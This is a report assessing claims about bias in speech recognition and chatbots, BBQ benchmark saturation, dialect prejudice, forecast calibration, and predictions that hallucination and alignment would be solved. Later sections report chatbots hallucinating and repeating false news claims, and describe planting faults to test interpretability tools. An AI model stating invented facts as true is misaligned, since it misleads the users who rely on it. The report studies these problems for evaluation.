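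Allison Koenecke, the lead author, made a more specific forecast, telling Inverse that if companies trained their acoustic models on more diverse speech, "we would expect a decrease in the racial gap". The Inverse article, *Listen to me*, described this in its own words as "an easy fix". Koenecke also suggested that companies use the study as a benchmark and repeat it over time, according to Scientific American's *How Speech-Recognition Software Discriminates against Minority Voices*. Repeating the study would have produced a series like NIST's for face recognition, but later researchers changed the speakers, the task or the software.

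### Later tests of Black and white speakers

*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested products from four of the five companies, excluding Microsoft. The paper appeared in October 2025, but the tests date from 2022. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine freely available models on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same set of sentences. The table compares these results with the 2020 results.

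| Test | Software | Kind of speech | Black speakers | White speakers | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues, 2020 | Average of five companies | Interviews | 35% | 19% | 1.8 |
| Scott and colleagues, tested in 2022 | Average of four companies | Word lists | 20% | 15% | 1.3 |
| Ginjala and colleagues, 2026 | Whisper-large-v3 | Set sentences | 10.2% | 9.4% | 1.1 |
| Ginjala and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | Set sentences | 8.5% | 2.8% | 3.0 |

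The tasks became easier as the error rates fell, so the drop may overstate progress. People speak more clearly and use fewer features of dialect when reading aloud than in an interview. The 2022 test also had only four speakers from each ethnic group, so one person with an error rate 20 points above the others' would raise a group's average by five points, as much as the gap between Black and white speakers.

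Results varied widely by company in 2022. Google's error rates were 26% for Black speakers and 16% for white speakers, and Apple's were 24% and 14%. IBM's error rate was 21% for both groups but 35% for Mexican American speakers, a gap that a comparison of only Black and white speakers would have missed.

In the 2026 test of nine models and seven ethnic groups, every model had its highest error rate for Black speakers. The difference from white speakers was statistically significant for every model except Whisper-large-v3. Whisper's rates for these two groups were nearly equal, but Qwen3-ASR-1.7B made fewer errors for both. Whisper's error rate for Black speakers was also 3.1 times its lowest rate for any group, which must have been about 3.3%.

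These recordings were fairly clean. Ginjala and colleagues also added noise, echoes and silence to them and to a second collection of recordings labelled by accent. When they inserted a silence a quarter as long as the recording, the gap between accents for Whisper's small version rose from a factor of 3.2 to 15. The model wrote far more wrong words for speakers with African accents and hardly any more for Canadians. Very heavy damage to the recordings narrowed the relative gap, because error rates became high for everyone. A smaller ratio in difficult conditions can therefore mean that the software works equally badly for all groups.

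Less evidence exists on the newest commercial products. *ASR Benchmarking for AAVE* (Akomoize, Aryal and Washington, 2026), a student poster from Howard University, reports preliminary tests of software from Amazon and Deepgram on African American English. Error rates were higher than on general benchmarks, but the poster gives no figures and has no white comparison group.

The tests of Black and white speakers are separate, one-time measurements. They show that freely available models still had a gap in 2026, but not how much the gap has changed since 2020 or whether Google kept its promise to make progress.

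### Whether accent gaps are shrinking

Researchers have better repeated measurements of error gaps for accents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran 16 speech recognition systems from 2021 to 2025 on the same eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared mainstream US or southern British English with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 points for Vietnamese English.

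The gap fell significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In the set with British and Irish accents, it then widened with each of the last few releases. The newest system, which Meta released in November 2025, had a gap of 9.2 points, equal to the average for the whole period.

This is good evidence against a steady, general improvement, but it doesn't rule out a slow one. With 16 systems, a correlation between release date and gap must be about 0.5 or stronger to be statistically significant, so the test could miss a modest decline. The systems also came from eight organizations with different aims. For the accent of people who speak the Ugandan language Nkore, Meta's MMS had an error rate 65 points higher than an earlier version of Whisper. Meta had built MMS to cover over a thousand languages, so this increase does not mean that a company had made its own product worse.

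Metzger and colleagues suggest that such setbacks go unnoticed because developers seldom test for them. Of the 61 evaluations on English recordings in the developers' own reports on these systems, only 12 took different accents into account. A developer that tests mainly on mainstream American English will notice when a new version gets worse at it, but may not notice the same decline for other accents.

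Roll and Graham reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, an August 2025 conference paper. They compared ten models and found that the relative error gap between native and non-native speakers often grew as models became larger and more accurate. Their averages combine very different recordings, such as native speakers in a laboratory and learners in an exam. One of their collections, the Speech Accent Archive, allows a closer comparison because everyone in it reads the same paragraph. The table gives the results on that archive for five sizes of Whisper.

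| Size of Whisper | Native speakers | Non-native speakers | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 3.6% | 11.9% | 8.3 points | 3.3 |
| Base | 2.5% | 9.4% | 6.9 points | 3.8 |
| Small | 1.3% | 5.6% | 4.3 points | 4.3 |
| Medium | 1.0% | 4.6% | 3.6 points | 4.6 |
| Large | 0.9% | 4.2% | 3.3 points | 4.7 |

The relative gap rises at every step while the absolute gap falls. Roll and Graham are right that the relative gap widens, but a non-native speaker who switches from the smallest model to the largest still gets about eight fewer wrong words per hundred, which is a clear improvement for dictation. On harder speech, the largest model still had error rates of 13% to 14% for language learners, so the small numbers in the table are not a good reason for an examiner to trust automatic marking of spoken English.

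Unlike NIST's face recognition tests, transcription tests have no threshold that holds one error rate constant, so a more accurate system can narrow the absolute gap between groups even if the relative gap stays the same or grows.

### Training on more varied speech

Several groups have tested Koenecke's forecast by fine-tuning a recognizer (training an existing model further on new recordings). *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) reported that this lowered the error rate for African American English by 7.7% and the relative disparity with mainstream American English by 38.9%. If the error rate for mainstream English stayed the same, these figures imply that the rate for African American English was about 25% higher than the mainstream rate before the training and 15% higher afterwards.

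Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) studied software that transcribes tutors and then rates how they talk to students. Fine-tuning on Black speech again reduced the gap without closing it. Black tutors had higher-quality teaching talk on human transcripts, but this advantage disappeared when the software rated automatic transcripts, so an employer who relied on those ratings would have underrated the Black tutors.

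The gains may not carry over to other recordings of the same dialect. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper on the collection of interviews with Black Americans, its average error rate on that collection fell from 34% to 27%. But its error rate on the documentary from Princeville rose from 29% to 82%, apparently because the model had adapted too closely to the collection.

Mojarad and Tang cite a study of Irish-language speech recognition in which training on a balanced mix of dialects still produced unequal error rates. Their own experiment tested two features of African American English, dropping "is" or "are", as in "she happy", and shortening a group of consonants at the end of a word, as in "tes" for "test". Dropping the verb raised the error rate for the whole utterance, while shortening the consonants mainly affected the word itself. Larger or better-trained models made fewer errors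 overall, but the effect of these two features did not consistently shrink. The experiment had no white comparison group and mostly used older, smaller models, so it provides little evidence about the size of the racial gap in the newest software.

### How a chatbot bias test works

Newer speech recognizers contain large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Ginjala and colleagues did not find that these models widened racial gaps, even though developers train them mostly on standard written English. Among the more accurate recognizers they tested, IBM's Granite-Speech-8B had the smallest relative gap between ethnic groups, and it contains a large language model.

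Chatbots can be biased in other ways, such as by assuming that a nurse is a woman. *BBQ* (2021), short for Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, tests whether a model relies on such stereotypes. Its developers generated 58,492 questions by inserting different groups of people into hand-written templates. Each template reflects a documented bias, and each question offers three answers, one of which is "unknown".

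*Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) gives an example about a board meeting that started late because a man and a woman had not arrived. The model is asked which of them was the secretary. The text does not include this information, so the correct answer is "unknown", and a model that picks the woman has followed a stereotype. A second version adds that the woman was running the meeting and the man was responsible for the notes, which makes the man the correct answer.

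Without the second version, a model could look unbiased and get a perfect score by answering "unknown" every time, even though it would fail whenever the text did contain the answer. BBQ therefore has separate accuracy figures for the ambiguous and the clear questions, along with two bias scores. According to *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025), the bias scores run from −100 to 100, and a score near zero indicates little bias.

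BBQ measures how a model answers questions about a man and a woman, not whether it works equally well for the men and women who use it. None of these figures is therefore an error gap in the sense used for face or speech recognition.

### What a near-perfect score can show

A test is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes them. One example is LibriSpeech, a standard set of recordings of people reading books aloud. All nine speech recognition models that Ginjala and colleagues tested on it had error rates between 1.5% and 3.5%. The older Wav2Vec2-large appeared slightly better than Whisper-large-v3, with an error rate of 1.8% compared with 1.9%. On more varied recordings of Americans reading set sentences, Wav2Vec2's error rate was 32% and Whisper's was 8%.

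The same can happen with BBQ. Suppose a model correctly answers "unknown" to 990 of 1,000 ambiguous questions and picks the stereotyped person in the other ten. Its accuracy is 99%, and its average bias over all the questions is 1 on a scale of 100, yet every guess it made followed the stereotype. The high score shows that the model rarely guesses on questions of this kind, which is an improvement over a model that often does, but not that it would avoid stereotypes when a task requires a guess.

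In many tasks, "unknown" is not an acceptable answer. A user who asks for a story about a secretary, for example, wants a character. A model could get a perfect BBQ score and still make the secretary a woman in nearly every story.

Another weakness of the test is its age. Its questions and answers have been public since 2021, and *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of models, gives the download address. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, so the training data may include the questions. A model could also have learned to recognize the format, in which two people differ in age, sex or race and one answer is "unknown". A score of 99% might then reflect familiarity with the test as well as fairness.

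A saturated test can still show a developer that something has gone wrong, for example if a new version of a chatbot scores 85% where the last one scored 99%. But Stanford HAI found that few leading developers publish BBQ results, so customers often can't use even this limited check.

### Names and dialects

OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) looks at how chatbots treat their users. Most earlier research concerned people that models evaluate, such as job applicants, but the paper suggests that people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's. ChatGPT can store a user's name and use it in later conversations, so its answers might differ depending on the sex or ethnic group the name suggests.

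Researchers can test chatbots for bias by sending the same request under different names and comparing the answers. They can't replay a whole conversation this way, because a different first answer could lead the user to write a different second message. The method therefore works better for single answers than for long conversations, where small differences might build up.

Such biases can matter even if no individual notices them. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a stereotype prompted by the user's name. Someone who gets ten answers a week would see one about every two years and would have nothing to compare it with. Across 100 million such users, the chatbot would give a million of these answers a week. BBQ could not detect this, since its questions don't depend on who is asking.

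Dialect can suggest a speaker's race more subtly than a name does. A phrase like "he a pastor", from one of Koenecke's recordings, can suggest that the speaker is Black. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) asked language models to make hypothetical decisions about people based only on how they speak. The models were more likely to assign speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs, to convict them of crimes and to sentence them to death. The stereotypes behind these choices were more negative than any that researchers had recorded in experiments on Americans' views of African Americans.

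The study also found that human feedback training did not reduce the dialect prejudice. In this training, people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. The training could even widen the gap between the models' open statements about Black people and their judgements of people who speak the dialect. A plausible reason is that raters can easily see and penalize an openly racist sentence, but can recognize a harsh judgement of one speaker as prejudice only by comparing it with a milder judgement of another.

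Any claim that rests on BBQ alone has a serious problem. BBQ names the groups in its questions, so a model can learn to answer carefully whenever a question mentions them. The text in the dialect experiment never mentioned race, and this caution did not carry over.

The decisions were hypothetical, so the results don't show how often a real employer or court would get a biased answer from a chatbot. The models tested were from 2024 or earlier, and companies have since replaced them. Applying the findings to the chatbots of late 2026 would require repeating the experiment on them. A newer model's higher score on BBQ would not show that the dialect prejudice had gone.

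### Verdict

Microsoft's October 2016 claim of human parity was partly right. The software matched the company's own measure of human accuracy, but more careful transcribers were more accurate. By August 2017, it matched them too on calls between strangers. The test fell well short of supporting the broader claim that the software recognized conversation as well as a person does, and Microsoft acknowledged that accents remained a problem.

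Google's 2020 commitment to "making progress" cannot be judged, because it included no measure or date and the 2022 test that compared Black and white speakers on Google's software had only four people in each group. Koenecke predicted that more diverse training data would reduce the racial gap, and it did in the two fine-tuning experiments that measured the gap. Inverse described this as an easy fix, but six years later Black speakers still had the highest error rate with every model in the largest recent comparison.

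The claim that human feedback training removes racial bias from chatbots did not hold for the models in the 2024 dialect study. Neither that study nor BBQ can show whether it holds for the models of late 2026. A near-perfect BBQ score supports a developer's claim that its model seldom answers BBQ's questions with a stereotype, but not a claim that the model is unbiased.

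## How well calibrated the forecasts were

The table below lists 29 claims from the earlier cases, with the evidence used to test each one. "Existing system" marks a claim about software already in use, and "best systems" marks a claim about the leading systems in the field. The last six rows contain pessimistic claims.

| Source | Claim | Kind | Tested by | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2016 | Software transcribes conversation as well as people do | Existing system | Error rates of careful human transcribers | Partly borne out |
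| Microsoft, 2018 | Gender classifier's errors fell up to 20-fold for darker skin and ninefold for women | Existing system | Repeat audit | Borne out |
| IBM, 2018 | Gender classifier's errors on darker women fell nearly tenfold | Existing system | Repeat audit | Partly borne out |
| IBM, 2018 | New tools against bias appear | Forecast for 2023 | Release of tools | Borne out |
| IBM, 2018 | Bias disappears | Forecast for 2023 | NIST error rates | Not borne out |
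| IBM, 2018 | Only unbiased AI survives | Forecast for 2023 | Products still on sale | Not borne out |
| IBM, 2018 | Systems that tackle bias are the most successful | Forecast for 2023 | Sales by size of gap | Cannot be judged |
| IntelliVision, 2018–2024 | Face recognition has zero gender or racial bias | Existing system | NIST error rates | Not borne out |
| Amazon, 2019 | Gender classifier shows no significant difference between ethnic groups | Existing system | 2021 tests on other photos | Not borne out |
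| Amazon, 2019 | The August 2018 audit results are out of date | Existing system | 2021 test on the same portraits | Borne out |
| ITIF, 2020 | The most accurate identification algorithms have undetectable gaps | Best systems | NIST false positive rates | Partly borne out |
| Security Industry Association, 2020 | The most accurate technologies have undetectable gaps | Best systems | NIST false positive rates | Partly borne out |
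| Google, 2020 | Speech recognition will become fairer | Forecast, no date | Repeat of the 2020 speech test | Cannot be judged |
| Koenecke, 2020 | More diverse training speech narrows the racial gap | Forecast, no date | Fine-tuning experiments | Borne out |
| Inverse, 2020 | The racial gap in speech recognition has an easy fix | Forecast, no date | 2026 test of nine models | Not borne out |
| Home Office, 2025 | New police algorithm has settings with no significant variation | Existing system | National Physical Laboratory test | Borne out |
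| Home Office, 2025 | New police algorithm has no statistically significant bias | Existing system | National Physical Laboratory test | Partly borne out |
| Home Office, 2025 | New police algorithm enters service | Forecast for 2026 | Start of the service | Cannot be judged yet |
| UK police leaders, 2025 | Safeguards protect the public from the old tool's bias | Existing system | Inspectorate's report | Not borne out |
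| Neil Basu, 2025 | Live face recognition is no longer discriminatory | Existing system | False alerts by ethnic group | Cannot be judged |
| Federation of American Scientists, 2026 | Absolute gaps fell even where relative gaps did not | Existing system | NIST error rates | Partly borne out |
| Federation of American Scientists, 2026 | Companies can soon reduce the gaps but not eliminate them | Forecast, no date | Future NIST results | Cannot be judged yet |
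| Security Industry Association, 2026 | The leading technologies have undetectable racial differences | Best systems | NIST false match rates | Not borne out |
| IBM, 2018 | Biased AI systems multiply | Forecast for 2023 | A count of biased systems | Cannot be judged |
| Gartner, 2018 | Bias causes errors in 85% of AI projects | Forecast for 2022 | A census of AI projects | Cannot be judged |
| Fortune, 2018 | Bias will probably persist | Forecast, no date | NIST error rates | Borne out |
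| NIST, 2019 | Exactly equal false match rates will prove impossible | Forecast, no date | A large test that finds equal rates | Cannot be judged |
| Experts surveyed by Pew, 2020 | Most AI systems will not put the public good first | Forecast for 2030 | Systems in use in 2030 | Cannot be judged yet |
| *Fairness through Feedback*, 2025 | Commercial classifiers misclassify up to 34.7% of dark-skinned women | Existing system | Repeat audit of 2018 | Not borne out |

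The table leaves out four claims that had no particular author. The evidence partly supported the claim that more photos of a neglected group reduce errors on that group. It did not support the other three, which were about equal training data, human feedback training and a hundredfold gap for African Americans.

### Why the claims are hard to score

None of the 29 claims came with a probability, so their hit rate can't show whether the forecasters were overconfident. Gartner's 85% is a share of projects, and the closest anyone came to giving a probability was Fortune's "probably". Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found the same problem in older forecasts.

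The claims were also chosen because they were prominent and someone had measured something relevant, so they are not a random sample. Six of the rows come from IBM. Regulators and journalists look for bold claims that might be false, and a company that says it has narrowed a gap a little seldom makes the news. The sample therefore probably looks worse than the average claim would.

Vendors also make claims partly to sell their products. A company benefits from a claim as soon as it advertises it, while any penalty comes much later, if at all. IntelliVision advertised its software as unbiased for about five years before the FTC acted. The slogan "only unbiased AI will survive" may not reflect what IBM's researchers believed. A score can therefore show how reliable the public statements were, but not how well the people behind them judged the future.

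Some forecasts are much easier than others. Open Philanthropy gives the example of predicting that the world will have more than 5 billion people in ten years. IBM's forecast of new tools against bias was nearly as easy.

### How researchers have scored vague forecasts

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) scored forecasts on their timing. A forecast counted as successful if it missed the actual date by no more than 30% of the forecast's length, so an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. About 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did. Expert forecasts were the most accurate about whether something would happen, while quantitative forecasts were the most accurate about when. The forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late.

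Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the same rule to 435 forecasts made at least ten years ahead. The success rate was 37% for technology forecasts, 48% for forecasts based on quantitative trends and 16% for those based on expert opinion, though nearly all of the expert forecasts came from one 1964 report. Forecasts that looked further ahead did not do worse, with a success rate of 34% at ten years and 36% beyond twenty, but the rule favors them by allowing eighteen years of leeway for a thirty-year forecast and only six for a ten-year one. Open Philanthropy, which commissioned the study, advised against drawing major conclusions from it, partly because it treated every forecast as a prediction of timing.

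Another approach is to give partial credit. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, took 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and removed caveats such as "if sufficient progress is made". Four to ten experts then rated each forecast from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The success rate depended on how it was measured. The average rating was 0.76, and 81% of the forecasts were at least half true. Counting every forecast that pointed to a promising line of research raised the figure to 89%.

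In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations as "very likely" by 2000 and wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of them. They called another 25 less likely and gave them roughly even odds, give or take a factor of five. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, inferred from this wording that they must have given the first 100 a probability above 83%, which is equivalent to odds of five to one. In Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), a panel judged fewer than half of the 100 to be good and timely. Muehlhauser puts the share at about 45% and concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. By comparison, untrained people who say they are 90% sure of an answer to a fairly hard general knowledge question are right 70% to 80% of the time.

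Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, reports on predictions that three science fiction writers made in their nonfiction. Arb Research, a consulting firm, collected the predictions and marked each as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. Karnofsky left the ambiguous ones out of the hit rates. The last two columns give the hit rates if the ambiguous predictions are counted as misses or as hits.

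| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Hit rate without ambiguous cases | Ambiguous as misses | Ambiguous as hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 56% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 54% |
| Robert Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 39% |

Arb also rated the difficulty of each prediction from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (not suggested by any trend). Heinlein got 1 of 17 difficult predictions right, excluding ambiguous cases, while Asimov got 10 of 21.

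The scores vary even more when forecasters score their own predictions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed that 86% of his 147 predictions were right, including 12 that he called "essentially correct". The blogger Dan Luu checked a list of Kurzweil's predictions that an article had cited for that figure, and found 7% accurate. *Assessing Kurzweil* was more favorable, calling him an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment", and found slightly more than 10% of the predictions impossible to decide. *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, a forum post, discusses the complaint that Karnofsky read such mixed results too generously.

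Researchers have a shorter record of AI forecasts to study. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, reduced 95 predictions of human-level AI to one date each, using the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range. Many of the dates lay 15 to 25 years ahead, and 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Their best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like other people's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that they had misread a spreadsheet column that recorded how each prediction was made, not who made it. Some people, including Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still repeats the finding.

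*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) gave people and OpenAI's GPT-4o the same evidence about 100 advances related to AI. People got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right, and GPT-4o got 52.5%, about the same as guessing. Many of the events had already happened when the people took part. The researchers told them to skip any they recognized, but hindsight may still have helped them. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the models of late 2026 would perform.

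### Reading every claim as 90% likely

Of the 23 optimistic claims, five cannot be judged. Of the other 18, five were borne out, six were partly borne out and seven were not. If the people who made the claims were each 90% sure, they were overconfident. That figure is too high for some of them, since Koenecke said only "we would expect" a smaller gap, but it suits phrases like "zero bias".

If a share q of the claims is true and the forecaster always gives the same probability p, the Brier score is

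(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first part measures poor calibration, and it is zero when the forecaster's confidence, p, equals the hit rate, q. The second part remains even then, because a forecaster who gives every claim the same probability cannot tell true claims from false ones.

If "partly borne out" counts as false, the hit rate is 5/18, or 28%. Assigning each claim a 90% probability then gives a score of (5 × 0.1² + 13 × 0.9²) / 18 = 0.59. The next table shows the scores under other ways of counting "partly borne out" claims. With half credit, each of these claims counts as 0.5 and adds (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16 to the sum of squared errors.

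| "Partly borne out" counts as | Hit rate, and matching confidence | Score at 90% | Score at matching confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 28% | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Left out | 42% | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Half true | 44% | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| True | 61% | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The results depend heavily on the scoring rule, but 90% confidence was too high under all four rules. Always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.25, or 0.17 with half credit, better than 90% in every row. Even the most lenient rule gives a hit rate of only 61%, below the 70% to 80% that Muehlhauser cites for untrained people answering quiz questions.

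Chance is an unlikely explanation. If each of 18 independent claims had a 90% chance of being true, seven or more would fail only about once in 850 tries. But the claims aren't independent, because IBM made several at once and the trade groups relied on the same NIST report. A more lenient judge might also call two of the failures partly true. The Security Industry Association's 2026 claim could qualify because gaps in false non-matches were small, and the police leaders' claim could qualify because some officers did make the checks. Counting both as hits would raise the hit rate to 72% at most, about as good as the quiz-takers'. Kott and Perconti had several experts rate each forecast, which would be a useful check here too.

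### Averages, dates and sellers

Microsoft's claim of human parity is the only one in the table about average accuracy, so we can't tell from the table whether such claims are more reliable than claims about gaps. NIST's results allow a rough comparison. Someone who in 2020 expected accuracy to keep improving at its long-run rate would have been nearly right about mugshot searches and too optimistic about verification. The gaps in false matches had no steady trend to extrapolate. This fits Kott and Perconti's findings on military technology, where forecasts about sensors, communications and command systems scored 0.87 on average and those about weapons, vehicles and protection scored 0.65. They cite Albright's suggestion that steady trends in computing made it easier to forecast.

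Forecasters have also been too cautious about average performance. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), professional forecasters in 2021 expected the best AI model to score 12.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. Many thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely. Progress was much faster than they expected, and AI experts underestimated it even more. It can therefore be reasonable to expect AI to improve quickly on average even when there is no good reason to expect its error gaps to close.

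Forecasts with deadlines were no easier to judge than those without. Of the 14 forecasts in the table, eight had a deadline, and six of those deadlines have passed. Three of these six forecasts can be judged, but the other three cannot, because nobody counted biased systems, compared sales with error gaps or surveyed AI projects. Three of the six undated forecasts can also be judged, since Koenecke's named something an experiment could test, Inverse's was a strong claim, and Fortune's needed only one biased system to come true.

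Vendors made nine of the 18 optimistic claims that can be judged. Of those nine, three were borne out, two were partly borne out, and four were not, for a hit rate of 33%, or 56% if the partly correct claims count. Among independent researchers, Koenecke's claim was borne out and the Federation's was partly borne out. Two claims are far too few to rank researchers against vendors, especially as *Fairness through Feedback*, also by researchers, made a pessimistic claim that failed.

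In this sample, whether a claim held up depended more on its scope than on who made it. The five optimistic claims that held up were narrow: a particular classifier had improved by a stated amount, or an algorithm had some settings without a significant gap. Most of those that failed were sweeping, such as claims of "zero" bias, of no difference between groups, or that only unbiased AI would survive. This is partly because one counterexample refutes a sweeping claim, but the people who made these claims could have known that and should have been less confident.

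### Scoring the pessimists

Only two of the six pessimistic claims can be judged. Fortune was right that bias would persist, and *Fairness through Feedback* was wrong about current classifiers. At 90% confidence, the two claims score (0.1² + 0.9²) / 2 = 0.41, which is between the strictest and most generous scores for the optimists, but two claims are too few to measure calibration. IBM's forecast that biased systems would multiply is very probably true, and so is NIST's that exactly equal false match rates will prove impossible. Counting both as correct would give the pessimists three out of four, but all three were easy predictions and would get little credit on a scale of difficulty like Arb's.

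None of the pessimists in the table said that the gaps could not be reduced at all. That forecast would have been wrong, because the gaps shrank in Microsoft's gender classifier and the Home Office's new algorithm. At 90% confidence, it would score 0.81, as badly as IBM's forecast that bias would disappear. A forecast made in 2018 with the same confidence that large gaps would remain in many systems in 2026 would score 0.01.

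## What the record says about predictions that alignment will be solved

Most predicted dates for solving alignment have not arrived, but some for ending hallucination have. Chatbots hallucinate when they state invented facts as if they were true, as they sometimes do. Their developers and users don't intend this, so hallucination is one part of the alignment problem. In 2023 the heads of two AI companies predicted roughly when hallucination would end.

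### The hallucination forecasts

In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of Inflection AI, predicted that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Crovitz writes in *AI gets accurate* that Gary Marcus, a scientist who often criticizes the industry, then offered to bet Suleyman $25,000, and later reported that Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" as a model that is still wrong 20% of the time.

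The same month, a professor in New Delhi asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the problem. Altman replied that OpenAI would get it to "a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years", and that by then "we won't still talk about these". O'Brien (2023), in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will go away*, also quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who predicted the opposite: "This isn't fixable."

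Altman's period ran from December 2024 to June 2025. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its new o3 model hallucinated on 33% of the questions in PersonQA, a test about public figures, compared with 16% for its predecessor, o1. In September it published results on another set of factual questions, SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The newer model gave about a third as many wrong answers because it declined far more often, and it gave slightly fewer correct ones.

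In 2026, hallucination rates still ranged from 22% to 94% in the test of 26 models that Stanford HAI reported. The rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't answer correctly. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 22% means it gives wrong answers to about 9 of the other 40, and 94% means about 38. The questions are hard, so ordinary users would see fewer errors.

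Suleyman's forecast failed under the usual meaning of "largely eliminated". Under the 20% definition that Marcus reported, some models would pass on some tests and others would not. Altman was partly right, because the best products had improved, but people were still talking about hallucinations. Suleyman later set a much easier target in *Agents of action*, forecasting that AI would be "way smarter and more accurate" in 2025.

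The choice of definition also affected a prediction market. About 700 people bet play money on Manifold's *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* The price implied a 5% chance in Manifold's earlier figures and 8% in later ones, though traders late in the market's life were mostly describing the present. In a follow-up market, *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?*, traders put the chance at 40%. Its creator suggested that a reduction of at least 95% would count, such as from 20% of answers to 1%, whereas Suleyman's reported definition would have required no reduction. The creator later ruled that a product could use web search and citations.

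Other optimists chose similar dates. Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says* (2024) reported a prediction that the problem would be solvable by about April 2025. The o3 results came out that month, though a problem can be solvable before it is solved. Crovitz, co-chief executive of NewsGuard, which rates news sources, expected models to begin to stop making things up in 2024. NewsGuard's audits found that leading chatbots repeated false news claims in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over that year the chatbots almost stopped declining to answer, whereas OpenAI's results had improved because its models declined more often.

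Bender's forecast has no date, and it cannot be judged if "fixable" means never making an error. Suzuki, in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accepts that some errors are unavoidable in theory but argues that they could become too rare to matter. NIST drew nearly the same distinction when it said that exactly equal false match rates are impossible but that much smaller gaps are a sensible goal.

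### Goals for 2027

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" within four years. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and use many copies of it to do the remaining work. In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power.

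The four years end in July 2027, so the verdict is "cannot be judged yet". The team has disbanded, but others could still solve the problem in time. OpenAI said success would mean evidence that convinces machine learning and safety researchers, which is a usable test. As of December 2026, those researchers do not agree that the problem has been solved.

OpenAI called the target very ambitious and said that success was not guaranteed, but it gave no probability. Setting a target doesn't mean predicting success, because a team may sensibly pursue a goal it expects to miss. If OpenAI had meant a 90% chance of success, failure would give it a Brier score of 0.81, but if it had meant 30%, the score would be 0.09.

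Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, set a narrower goal in April 2025. Anthropic aimed to reach the point by 2027 where interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, "can reliably detect most model problems". "By 2027" could mean the start of that year, which is less than a month away, or the end of it.

"Most" is harder to check, because nobody knows how many problems a model has. Researchers can instead plant faults and count how many a tool finds. If it finds 15 of 20, it has detected 75%. Amodei described an experiment in which some teams found a planted fault, partly with interpretability tools. But a tool that finds most planted faults might do worse on faults that arise by accident.

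The leading optimists were more careful in 2026. In January Leike, by then at Anthropic, published an essay called "Alignment is not solved but it increasingly looks solvable". The boldest formal claim was about existing models and appeared in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which argued that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". This meant that the company had probably not overlooked a model that had dangerous aims in most situations.

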